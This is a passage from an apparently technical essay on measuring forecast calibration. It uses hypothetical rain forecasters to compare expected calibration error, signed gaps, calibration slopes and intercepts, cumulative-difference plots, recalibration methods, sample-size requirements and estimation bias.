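The same calculation gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.67 for C, 0.52 and 1.06 for B, and −0.52 and 1.06 for D. The slopes for B and D are not exactly 1 because a constant error of ten percentage points is not constant in log-odds. Moving from 40% to 50% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while moving from 80% to 90% adds 0.81.

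*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) explains how to read the slope and intercept for medical risk models. The estimated risks are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and too moderate if it is above 1. They are too high overall if the intercept is negative, so the intercept and the signed gap have opposite signs. In one of the paper's examples, a model for coronary artery disease had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63.

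Psychologists use the same two parameters for human judgement. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) calls them extremity and over- or under-prediction, and swaps their Greek letters. Its participants estimated the probability that a cell was a blast, an immature blood cell. In the first phase, the average slope was between 0.27 and 0.30 in all three groups. With a slope of 0.285 and no shift, a stated 90% corresponds to a true frequency of 65%.

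There are two kinds of calibration intercept, and confusing them can reverse the conclusion. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* uses both. One method fits the intercept and slope together, as above. The other fixes the slope at 1 and fits only the intercept. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* explains that this second method aims to align the mean prediction with the observed frequency. For B, the two intercepts are nearly the same, 0.52 and 0.51.

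Suppose a forecaster in a desert town says 5% and 20% equally often, and it rains on 10% and 15% of those days, respectively. The mean forecast and the overall frequency are both 12.5%, and the intercept is 0 when the slope is fixed at 1. When the two are fitted together, the slope is 0.30 and the intercept is −1.32. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* fits them together and takes a negative intercept to suggest that predictions are too high overall, which would be wrong here. The jointly fitted intercept describes what would happen after a forecast of 50%, which this forecaster never makes. The signed gap, or the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, is a safer way to check whether predictions are too high on average.

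### A miscalibrated forecaster with intercept 0 and slope 1

Forecaster E says 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% equally often, like the others, and it rains on 10%, 50%, 70% and 70% of those days. The curve starts below the diagonal, crosses it between 20% and 40%, and crosses back between 60% and 80%. Every forecast is ten points off, so the ECE is again 0.1.

E's errors are +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. They add up to zero, and still do when weighted by the log-odds, because each error at a negative log-odds value has an equal one at the matching positive value. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 therefore satisfy both conditions of the regression exactly, and more data would not change this. Both signed gaps are also zero, and the overconfident and underconfident parts are 0.05 each.

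Van Calster and colleagues warn that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a curve close to the diagonal. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022) describes the problem more generally. Any method that fits a curve and then measures its distance from the diagonal will misjudge the error if the true curve lies outside the family it can fit. Cox's family contains only straight lines in log-odds, so it cannot fit E's curve, which bends twice. Larger families can fit more curves but also fit more of the noise, so Kängsepp and colleagues look for flexible families with few parameters.

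### Plots of cumulative differences

A plot that needs neither bins nor a chosen family of curves would reveal E's error. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, recommend sorting the n forecasts from lowest to highest and keeping a running total of outcome minus prediction:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\,(Y_j - p_j).$$

The horizontal axis shows the share of forecasts counted so far, k/n. If the forecasts are calibrated, the line stays close to zero, apart from random wandering. The line climbs where predictions are too low and falls where they are too high. Its slope between any two points is the average error over the forecasts in between.

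A's line climbs with a slope of 0.1 through the forecasts of 20% and 40%, reaches 0.05 halfway along, and returns to zero by the end. B's line climbs throughout and ends at 0.10. C's and D's lines are these two shapes upside down. E's line falls, climbs and falls again. The height at the right-hand end is the signed gap with its sign reversed, and a peak or trough before the end marks where the calibration curve crosses the diagonal.

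The method assumes that no two forecasts are equal, so Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues put tied forecasts in random order and change them very slightly. With only four forecast values, as here, the random order affects the line within each group of tied forecasts but not its height at the end of the group. *Cumulative differences between paired samples* (2023) uses one point per distinct value. In its simulated examples, the cumulative graphs showed variations that reliability diagrams with 10 or 100 bins obscured. The main disadvantage of a cumulative plot is that it has to be read by its slope, and most readers are used to judging height. The line can be far above zero where the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because of errors earlier in the plot.

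Two statistics each reduce the plot to one number. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the line's greatest distance from zero, and the Kuiper statistic is its highest point minus its lowest, including the starting point at zero. Both are 0.05 for A and C and 0.10 for B and D. They again lose the direction of the error, so A ties with C and B with D. B's score is also twice A's, although every forecast by either is ten points off.

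Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that the Kuiper statistic is the largest total error over any unbroken stretch of the sorted forecasts. It therefore can't exceed the ECE, and it shrinks as the curve crosses the diagonal more often, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a forecaster used a hundred values equally often and was alternately ten points too high and too low, the ECE would be 0.1 and the Kuiper statistic only 0.001. Such a curve is implausible, but the same cancelling removes much of the random noise that inflates a binned ECE. This makes the statistic a reasonable test of whether any miscalibration exists, but a poor measure of the typical error.

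| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Signed gap | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident part | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Underconfident part | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0.52 | 0 | −0.52 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.67 | 1.06 | 1 |
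| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Kuiper | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Cumulative plot | Up, then down | Up throughout | Down, then up | Down throughout | Down, up, down |

Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, used the cumulative plot to test the mean error and the shape separately. They draw a straight line, the "bridge", from the start of the plot to its end. They test the mean error using the height of the plot at its end, and the shape using the greatest distance between the plot and the bridge. In their version, each forecast moves the plot to the right in proportion to p(1 − p), the variance of the outcome if the forecast is correct. If the forecasts are calibrated, the two results are independent in large samples, and the test combines them into one p-value. B's plot is never more than 0.005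 from its bridge, so nearly all of B's error is in the mean. A's plot ends at zero, so all of A's error is in the shape.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau applied the test to a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack. They fitted the model to only 500 patients and checked it on 23,034 others. The mean predicted risk was within about 0.1 percentage points of the death rate, so a signed gap alone would have suggested that the model was fine. The test of the mean found no significant difference (p = 0.49). But the plot rose and then fell, like A's, and the test of the shape gave p < 0.001. The plot peaked at a predicted risk of 23%. On average, the model overstated the risk by 8.6 points above that level and understated it by 0.4 points below it.

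The simulations also included the usual joint test of whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. It was the most powerful test when the true curve was a straight line in log-odds, as theory predicts, but it could have low power when the curve bent. The bridge test generally did better than a test using only the plot's greatest distance from zero, except in cases like B, where only the mean was wrong and the bridge added no information.

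### Which correction fits which shape

The direction of the error matters most when somebody wants to correct the forecasts. Temperature scaling, a common correction in machine learning since Guo and colleagues' 2017 paper, divides all log-odds by one number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0% and 100%. For two outcomes, temperature scaling is Cox's regression with the intercept fixed at 0 and the slope β equal to one over the temperature. An intercept shift adds one number to all log-odds and leaves the slope at 1. The table shows the results of fitting each correction by maximum likelihood.

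| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted temperature | 1.80 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.036 | 0.10 | 0.024 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fitted intercept shift | 0 | +0.51 | 0 | −0.51 | 0 |
| ECE after intercept shift | 0.10 | 0.019 | 0.10 | 0.019 | 0.10 |

Temperature scaling removes about two thirds of A's error. The 80% forecast becomes 68%, close to the true 70%, and the 60% forecast becomes 56%, compared with a true 50%. Temperature scaling doesn't change B's forecasts, because the best temperature for them is exactly 1. B's errors are all −0.1 and the log-odds of its four forecasts sum to zero, so the errors weighted by log-odds also sum to zero. The intercept shift doesn't change A's forecasts, because their mean is already right, but it removes about four fifths of B's error. B's 20% forecast becomes 29%, and its 80% forecast becomes 87%.

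*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* advises users to check the sign of mean confidence minus accuracy before adjusting the temperature. The temperature should go up if confidence is too high and down if it is too low. Someone who knew only that the ECE was 0.1 could adjust it in the wrong direction. Applying A's temperature of 1.80 to C would turn 80% into 68% when the true figure is 90%, and would raise C's ECE from 0.10 to 0.18. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* similarly found that, in practice, many calibration methods overcorrected their models and tended to make underconfidence worse.

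The sign of the entropic calibration difference, one of the metrics in Lane's review, shows which way to adjust the temperature. The metric is the average product of the error (prediction minus outcome) and the log-odds of the prediction. It is +0.09 for A, −0.09 for C, and zero for B, D and E, although Lane writes that a classifier with a value of zero is perfectly calibrated. The metric equals the rate at which the log loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened) changes as one stretches the log-odds, so zero means only that no temperature other than 1 would improve the fit.

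B's fitted temperature of 1 depends on B using low and high forecasts equally often. In a drier town, where three quarters of B's forecasts were 20% or 40%, the fitted temperature would be 1.31. Applying it would reduce the ECE from 0.10 to 0.08 by moving forecasts of 20% and 40% up towards the truth, to 26% and 42%. But it would also lower the forecasts of likely rain, which were already too low. A forecast of 80% would become 74%, although it rains on 90% of those days. The signed gap of −0.1 would have suggested an intercept shift instead, which would raise all four forecasts.

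Neither correction changes any of E's forecasts. Isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls, would recover all four of E's frequencies from a long record. With a short record, it would also fit the noise. Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to calculate only the intercept and slope for a small dataset.

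## How many forecasts are needed to tell two shapes apart

So far, the records of A to D have been long enough that chance played no part. With only five forecasts at each value, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will often see no rain after the 20% forecasts, or rain after two of the five, and the reliability diagram can take almost any shape. The number of forecasts needed depends on the question. About 80 are enough to tell A from B if those two candidates were named in advance. Confirming an error of ten percentage points at each of the four values separately can take about 760.

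### The sample-size formula

Most of these questions are about whether an average of n terms, such as outcome minus prediction, has one expected value or another. Let δ be the difference between the two values, and let σ₀ and σ₁ be the standard deviations of a single term under the null hypothesis (the default assumption) and the alternative. If the forecasts are independent, the average is roughly normally distributed, with standard deviation σ₀/√n under the null and σ₁/√n under the alternative.

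A test with a two-sided error of 5% rejects the null hypothesis when the average is more than 1.96 σ₀/√n away from its expected value. For a power of 80%, the alternative has to put 80% of its distribution beyond that limit, which requires its centre to lie another 0.84 σ₁/√n further out. The distance δ must cover both parts:

$$\delta = \frac{1.96\,\sigma_0 + 0.84\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma_0 + 0.84\,\sigma_1}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

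The standard deviations come from the variance f(1 − f) of an outcome with frequency f.

### Different questions about the same forecasters

A and B see the same frequencies of rain after forecasts of 20% and 40%, so only the forecasts of 60% and 80% can separate them. In that upper half, it rains on 60% of A's days and 80% of B's, a difference of 0.2. The average variance is 0.23 for A and 0.15 for B, which gives standard deviations of 0.48 and 0.39. With A as the null hypothesis,

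$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.48 + 0.84 \times 0.39}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 40.$$

Only half of all forecasts are in the upper half, so the whole record needs about 80.

Testing whether B is calibrated is harder, because its signed gap differs from a calibrated forecaster's by only 0.1. The average variance is 0.20 for a calibrated forecaster who uses these four values and 0.19 for B, so the formula gives about 155 forecasts. Testing D takes the same number.

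The signed gap cannot detect A's error, however many forecasts there are, but it can be detected with mean confidence minus accuracy, which contrasts the errors in the upper half with those in the lower half. This measure requires about 165 forecasts for A and about 145 for C, whose outcomes vary less.

Confirming the error at each value takes far more forecasts. For a ten-point error, it takes about 110 to 190 forecasts at a single value, depending on the value and the direction of the error. The hardest case is a forecast of 40% or 60% when it rains half of the time. If the forecaster uses all four values equally often, collecting 190 forecasts at the hardest value requires about 760 in total.

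| Question | Measure | Difference | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or D? | Signed gap | 0.2 | 37 |
| A or C? | Upper half against lower half | 0.2 | 40 |
| A or B? | Rain frequency in the upper half | 0.2 | 80 |
| Is B calibrated? | Signed gap | 0.1 | 155 |
| Is A calibrated? | Upper half against lower half | 0.1 | 165 |
| Is each value off by 0.1? | Four separate tests | 0.1 | Up to 760 |

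Even 760 forecasts are too few for the last question. Running four tests at 5% each raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%. Dividing the 5% among the tests (the Bonferroni correction) increases the total to about 1,080 forecasts, which still gives only an 80% chance of finding the error at the values where it is hardest to detect. An 80% chance of finding all four of A's errors requires about 1,460.

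A combined test needs far fewer forecasts. The chi-squared test squares the error at each of the four values, divides it by the variance expected from chance, and adds the results. With roughly 230 forecasts, it can detect any of the sixteen curves with ten-point errors. But like other squared measures, it does not show the direction of the errors.

### What raises the number

Since δ is squared in the denominator, halving the error roughly quadruples the number of forecasts needed. If B's forecasts were too low by five points instead of ten, the number would rise from 155 to about 625. If they were too low by one point, it would be about 15,700. Hallenbeck's 123 rain forecasts have a signed gap of −0.032, which would take about 1,500 forecasts to detect reliably. His forecasts looked too low, but a calibrated forecaster could easily have produced the same record.

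A calibration slope is hard to detect when the predictions span a narrow range. A's slope is 0.56. Another forecaster with the same slope who predicted only 20% and 80% would be off by about 11.6 points at each value, and it would take only about 100 forecasts to detect the contrast between the halves. If that forecaster predicted only 40% and 60%, the error would be 4.4 points and it would take about 1,000 forecasts. The signed gap does not have this problem, because a constant error is the same size wherever the predictions lie.

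Rare events raise the number of forecasts needed in two ways. First, if most forecasts are low, few fall in the upper half of the range. Telling A from B takes 40 forecasts above 50%, so if only one forecast in ten is that high, the record has to contain 400. Second, the errors are smaller in absolute terms. An event forecast at 1% that happens 1.5% of the time and an event forecast at 20% that happens 30% of the time are both 50% more common than predicted, but detecting the error takes about 3,540 forecasts for the first and about 137 for the second. The number of events differs much less, at about 53 and 41, so clinical researchers often state their requirements in events, as Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021) do in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*.

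The formula also assumes that forecast errors are independent. Neighbouring towns usually get rain on the same days, so forecasts for ten of them on one day provide less evidence than ten forecasts on separate days. If forecasts come in groups of g, and the errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, the signed gap requires 1 + (g − 1)ρ times as many forecasts. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 2.8, so B needs about 430 forecasts instead of 155.

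### When nobody knows the shape

These calculations rely on four repeated forecast values. If forecasts rarely repeat, an analyst has to assume something about how the calibration curve behaves between one prediction and the next. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that assuming the curve is continuous is not enough. For any test that gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, and any number of forecasts, there are continuous curves with an average error of at least 0.1 that the test will miss about 95% of the time, which is no better than rejecting 5% of forecasters at random.

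The theorem holds because a continuous curve can swing above and below the diagonal any number of times. If it swings quickly enough, neighbouring forecasts have opposite errors and no stretch of the record shows a consistent error. A long enough record will reveal the swings of any given curve, because their width is fixed. But for every record length, some curve swings too quickly to be detected, so no single length is enough for all curves.

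Real forecasters are unlikely to behave like this, and a limit on how sharply the error can change makes a guarantee possible. Lee and colleagues use a smoothness number s. When s is at most 1, the errors at two predictions a distance d apart can differ by no more than L·dˢ, where L is a constant. With s = 1, this simply limits the steepness of the error curve. When s is between 1 and 2, the limit applies to how quickly the steepness itself changes, so a larger s means a smoother curve. The smallest average error that a test can reliably detect is then

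$$\varepsilon = c\; n^{-2s/(4s+K-1)},$$

where n is the number of forecasts and K is the number of possible outcomes, which is 2 for rain or no rain. The constant c depends on s, L, K, the spread of the predictions and the error rates that the analyst will accept. This is a minimax rate. It holds for the worst curve of the given smoothness, and no test can achieve a better exponent.

For two outcomes, a rough argument leads to the same exponent. Suppose the predictions are divided into m bins and the squared errors are added up, as in the chi-squared test. The sum's chance variation grows with √m, so detecting an error of size ε requires nε² to be about √m. The bins must also be narrow enough that opposite errors don't cancel within a bin. On a curve of smoothness s, a swing as narrow as one bin can only reach a height of about 1/mˢ, so m bins are enough to catch errors larger than that.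 Substituting ε = 1/mˢ into the first condition gives m = n^(2/(4s+1)) and ε = n^(−2s/(4s+1)).

The exponent is easier to judge if we invert it to see how quickly the required number of forecasts grows as the error shrinks.

| Assumption, with two outcomes | Forecasts needed grow as | Error half as large | Error a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known shape | 1/ε² | × 4 | × 100 |
| Smooth curve, s = 2 | 1/ε^2.25 | × 4.8 | × 178 |
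| Limited steepness, s = 1 | 1/ε^2.5 | × 5.7 | × 316 |
| Rough curve, s = 0.5 | 1/ε³ | × 8 | × 1,000 |

If 1,000 forecasts were enough to find an error of 0.1 on a curve of limited steepness, finding an error of 0.01 would take about 316,000. For a known shape, it would take 100,000. When there are ten possible outcomes and all ten probabilities are checked together, the exponent for s = 1 rises from 2.5 to 6.5, so halving the error multiplies the number of forecasts needed by about 90. A confidence diagram reduces the problem to two outcomes, right and wrong, but allows the cancellations described earlier.

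The test that achieves the rate uses more bins as the record grows. For s = 1 and two outcomes, it uses 15 bins with 1,000 forecasts and 39 with 10,000. Since s is unknown in practice, Lee and colleagues also give a version that tries 2, 4, 8 and more bins and splits the 5% error among the attempts, which worsens the rate by only a logarithmic factor. In their simulations, tests with a fixed number of bins and tests of the intercept and slope missed a rapidly swinging curve that this test could detect.

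The test also has to remove the part of the squared error that comes from chance. With k forecasts at each value, the expected squared distance from the diagonal is e² + f(1 − f)/k. Averaged over the four values, this is 0.20/k for a calibrated forecaster and 0.01 + 0.15/k for C. The two are equal at k = 5, or 20 forecasts in all, so in a shorter record C will look better calibrated, on average, than a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Lee and colleagues construct a smooth curve that is too moderate in the same way, and prove that with one choice of bins the problem persists in arbitrarily long records. Their correction subtracts each forecast's own squared error from the total for its bin. Only products of errors from different forecasts remain, and these average zero if the forecaster is calibrated.

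The theorem guarantees the rate only up to a constant, and the constant can matter more than the exponent. For 10,000 forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, with two outcomes and 39 bins, the theorem's explicit limit for rejecting calibration corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.063. If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, chance would push the error above about 0.017 only 5% of the time, so the limit is nearly four times as high as a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can be conservative and recommend finding it by simulation instead. An analyst keeps the predictions, draws random outcomes with those probabilities thousands of times, and records how large the statistic gets when calibration is perfect.

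Their tests on image classifiers also show that the ECE alone is a poor guide to statistical significance. They recalibrated a network in several ways and checked each version on 8,000 images. A version with an ECE of 1.84% passed, while one with an ECE of 1.57% failed. The two results are not fully comparable, because the version that failed gave only a limited set of values and went through a different test.

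### Distance from calibration

Measuring the distance from calibration instead of the ECE also avoids the impossibility result. This distance is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make them calibrated. A curve that swings rapidly across the diagonal has a large ECE but a small distance, because tiny changes can merge neighbouring predictions whose errors cancel. Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, study a version of the distance that depends only on the predictions and outcomes. They prove that on the order of 1/ε² forecasts are necessary and sufficient to detect a distance of ε, without assuming smoothness.

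The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the distance can be much smaller than the ECE. For B it is 0.1, since the mean prediction has to rise from 50% to 60%. For A it is at most 0.04. The definition allows the changes to depend on the outcome, so one can take wet days making up a tenth of the 20% forecasts and move them to 80%, and take dry days making up a tenth of the 80% forecasts and move them to 20%. The same exchange between 40% and 60% leaves all four values perfectly calibrated. Half of the forecasts change by 0.06 on average and the other half by 0.02, so the overall average is 0.04. A test guaranteed to detect distances of 0.1 is therefore not guaranteed to detect A's miscalibration, although A and B have the same ECE.

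Hu and colleagues require only that a test be right with probability at least two thirds, both when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and when the distance is ε or more. Between those cases, either answer is acceptable. Suppose someone always forecasts a 60% chance of rain, and it rains on either 60% or 50% of days. By the normal approximation, about 18 forecasts are enough to be right two thirds of the time in each case. A test with a two-sided error of 5% and a power of 80% needs about 190. Both numbers are of order 1/ε². The proof that 1/ε² is necessary uses the same example with a constant of 0.08, so for ε = 0.1 it rules out only records of eight forecasts or fewer. By the matching theorem, some fixed but unspecified multiple of 1/ε² is enough.

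Some related measures need more data. The convolved ECE adds random noise to the predictions before comparing them with the outcomes, and the surrogate interval calibration error averages over bins with randomly placed edges. Hu and colleagues prove that testing either of them takes at least about 1/ε^2.5 forecasts, apart from a logarithmic factor for the convolved ECE. At ε = 0.01, 1/ε^2.5 is ten times 1/ε². The proof uses many evenly spaced predictions, each wrong by about the gap to its neighbour, in a random direction. The exponent is the same as in Lee and colleagues' result for curves of limited steepness, and in both cases it comes from the square root of the number of separate errors. In a simulation with a true distance of 0.01, a test based on a measure closely related to the distance gave the right value with 1,025 forecasts, while the convolved ECE was still at 0.03 with 2,049.

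### Measures that are testable and useful for decisions

Forecasts can be a small distance from calibration and still lead to bad decisions. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, adapt an example in which it rains on three days out of four. A forecaster says 74% before every wet day and 76% before every dry one. Changing each forecast by one point, to 75%, would make them calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.01, but the ECE is 0.385. A person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 75% will be wrong every day.

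Rossellini and colleagues call a measure actionable if a small value limits the harm from trusting the forecasts, and testable if one can estimate it reliably from a finite sample. The ECE is actionable because, for a choice between two actions, someone who trusts the forecasts loses at most the ECE compared with the best rule based on those forecasts. But it is not testable unless the forecaster uses a limited set of values, for much the same reason as in Lee and colleagues' theorem.

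Rossellini and colleagues' compromise, the cutoff calibration error, is the largest total error over any range of predictions, which is essentially the Kuiper statistic from the cumulative plot. Trusting the forecasts adds at most twice this error to the loss, compared with using the best rule that never reverses their order. They think this is the right comparison because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

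They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails), the estimate is within

$$\frac{20 + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

of the true value. For δ = 0.05 this is about 22.4/√n. With 500 forecasts the margin is 1, which says nothing, as no cutoff error can exceed 1. A margin of 0.1 takes about 50,000 forecasts, although 155 are enough to detect B's error with the signed gap. The bound has to hold for every forecaster and every true error, so some of this caution is unavoidable. For a calibrated forecaster who uses A's four values, the large-sample distribution of the Kuiper statistic gives a 95% limit of about 1.12/√n, or 0.05 with 500 forecasts. The guarantee and the practical test both improve with √n, but their constants differ by a factor of 20, which means a factor of 400 in the number of forecasts.

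*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) objects to considering only rules that preserve the order of the forecasts, arguing that this covers forecasts that are too high or too low throughout but neglects overconfidence and underconfidence. I think that goes too far. A is overconfident, but the right correction, to 30%, 50%, 50% and 70%, doesn't reverse the order, and A's cutoff error is 0.05. The objection applies if the calibration curve falls somewhere, for example if it rains more often after forecasts of 40% than after forecasts of 60%.

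Dropping the restriction creates a different problem. Bairaktari and colleagues consider a calibrated forecaster whose predictions are all different and lie between one third and two thirds. Once the outcomes are known, replacing each prediction with the outcome that followed it always "improves" the record, by at least 1/9 under squared-error loss, however long the record is. So no measure can both cover every rule for people who act on the exact forecasts and shrink to zero in long samples from calibrated forecasters.

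Their solution is to have people round the forecasts before acting on them, so that each rounded value has a track record. An ordinary binned ECE then becomes both testable and actionable, but its error shrinks only as 1/n^(1/3). They also introduce the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), which chooses the fineness of the rounding to match the size of the calibration error. For calibrated forecasters, its error shrinks at least as fast as (ln n)/√n, and they prove that no measure of this kind can have an error that shrinks faster than 1/√n. Because of the logarithm, if all the unstated constants were 1, the bound for the SCDL would fall below that for the binned ECE only after roughly 25 million forecasts. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors can be much smaller. In most of their experiments, the SCDL varied less from sample to sample than the other measures.

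In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) study which corrections one can allow and still be able to estimate the loss. Each correction raises some set of forecasts above a threshold. The answer depends on the VC dimension d of these sets, which is the largest number of forecasts they can split into two groups in every possible way. A sample of order d/ε² is enough, up to logarithmic factors, and at least about √d forecasts are necessary. Corrections that preserve the order of the forecasts have d = 1, because they can only separate high forecasts from low ones. Allowing up to r separate ranges above the threshold gives d = 2r, which still makes estimation feasible.

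If every correction of limited steepness is allowed, d is infinite and no finite sample is enough. Lee and colleagues could build a test under limited steepness because they also required the average error to be at least ε, which rules out very narrow swings. A correction that only has to cross a decision threshold can do so any number of times with tiny movements, and each crossing changes the decision. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and proves that it is both testable and actionable.

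None of this work is meant to show whether forecasts are too high or too low. On the loss scale that Rossellini and colleagues use, trusting the forecasts at the worst threshold leads to a loss of 0.025 per forecast for each of A, B, C and D. But the remedy depends on the direction of the error. It rains after only half of A's 60% forecasts, so someone who loses that amount through them should have acted on them less often. With B, it rains after 70% of the 60% forecasts, and the same loss comes from acting too rarely.

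## Simulations in which the true curve is known

Simulations help estimate how far a typical published ECE is from the true calibration error. Theory sets limits on what any test can achieve but does not give this distance, and researchers cannot measure it from real records because they never observe the true curve. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the calibration curve, draws random outcomes from it and computes the ECE without using the curve. The bias is the average estimate over thousands of repetitions minus the true error.

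### The noise floor

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on 50 days each. Rain should follow the 20% forecasts on about 10 days, but 7 or 13 would not be unusual. The observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 0.057. For a normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation, so the 20% point is 0.045 from the diagonal on average. The average distance is also 0.045 for the 80% point, and 0.055 for the 40% and 60% points. The estimated ECE is the mean of the four distances, so it averages 0.05 although the true ECE is zero.

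The same calculation works for any set of bins:

$$\text{expected ECE under perfect calibration} \approx \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\bar{p}_b\,(1-\bar{p}_b)}{n_b}}.$$

This is the noise floor of the ECE. For the forecaster above, it equals 0.71/√N, so it takes about 5,000 forecasts to bring the floor down to 0.01. The ECE of a single record varies around the floor, and with 200 forecasts, roughly one record in twenty would have an ECE of 0.085 or more.

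If Hallenbeck's 123 rain forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, their ECE in five bins would have averaged about 0.065. Their actual ECE was 0.049, lower than that average.

The floor exists because the ECE uses the absolute value of each gap. A calibrated forecaster's signed gaps average zero across records, but every chance deviation adds to the ECE, whatever its sign. Chance can also produce the same shapes as real errors. Each of the four points is about equally likely to lie above or below the diagonal, so among records with no point exactly on it, about a quarter show one of the patterns of A to D.

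Noise adds much less to the ECE when the real error is large. B's predictions are ten points too low at every value, so chance rarely moves a point across the diagonal, and upward and downward deviations nearly cancel. The next table gives the expected ECE for forecasters who use the same four values and whose predictions are too low by the same amount at each value.

| True ECE | Expected ECE, 200 forecasts | Expected ECE, 2,000 forecasts |
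|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| 0.02 | 0.053 | 0.023 |
| 0.05 | 0.065 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.103 | 0.100 |

With 200 forecasts, a true error of two percentage points raises the expected ECE by only 0.003, while the standard deviation of the ECE is about 0.02. An ECE of 0.05 from this many forecasts is not evidence of miscalibration.

Using more bins raises the error measured for a calibrated forecaster, because each bin holds fewer forecasts. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* gives the exact expectation for the squared version of the error. If n predictions from a calibrated forecaster are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and grouped into K bins of equal width, the expectation is very nearly K/(6n). The 6 comes from p(1 − p), which averages 1/6 over that range. With 15 bins, the square root of this expectation is 0.11 for 200 forecasts and 0.022 for 5,000.

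The noise floor also depends on the predictions. It is about 0.011 for 200 forecasts split equally between 2% and 98%, and 0.039 for 200 split between 40% and 60%. The bolder of two perfectly calibrated forecasters would therefore tend to get the lower ECE. Boelts, Schröder and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters*, which uses networks to infer the unknown settings of scientific simulations. The amount of training changes how a network's answers spread over the confidence bins, which changes the noise floor. They propose comparing each ECE with a baseline for a perfectly calibrated classifier, since no single baseline value suits every network.

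### Simulated image classifiers

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) simulated records that resemble those of real image classifiers. For each of ten trained networks, they fitted a smooth distribution to the confidence scores and a rising curve to the accuracy at each score. They treated the fitted curve as the truth and drew 1,000 artificial test sets at each sample size. They used confidence diagrams with 15 bins and measured root-mean-square error instead of average absolute error.

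The ordinary binned estimate was most biased for perfectly calibrated models. In simulations that varied the true error directly, the estimate for a calibrated model could still be off by two percentage points with 5,000 samples, which agrees with the 0.022 above. With 200 samples, an estimate of 12% could correspond to a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidence scores were spread.

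Equal-count bins consistently gave less bias than equal-width bins. Image classifiers are confident about most pictures, so equal-width bins put nearly everything in the top bin and leave only a few cases in each of the lower ones. Roelofs and colleagues also proposed an estimate that keeps adding equal-count bins as long as the observed frequencies rise from each bin to the next. This estimate had the lowest bias for the realistic classifiers. For perfectly calibrated ones, an older method that subtracts the expected noise from each bin did better, so the choice between the two depends on how well calibrated one already believes the model to be.

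The bias can also lead to choosing the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of the ten networks. Choosing by the ordinary estimate gave the best method under the fitted curves for only three networks, while choosing by the estimate with rising bins did so for seven. They also warn against training networks to minimize a naive calibration error computed on small batches. They consider batches of fewer than about a thousand examples potentially flawed, and one such training method used 128.

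A separate simulation tested whether these estimates could detect miscalibration. The predictions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and after a prediction of p the event happened with frequency pᵈ. When d is above 1, the curve lies below the diagonal, so every prediction is too high. The null hypothesis was a true error of zero, and the false-alarm rate was set at 5%. Detecting a root-mean-square error of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500 samples only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. Both limits applied to the ordinary estimate with equal-width bins and to the more sensitive one with rising bins.

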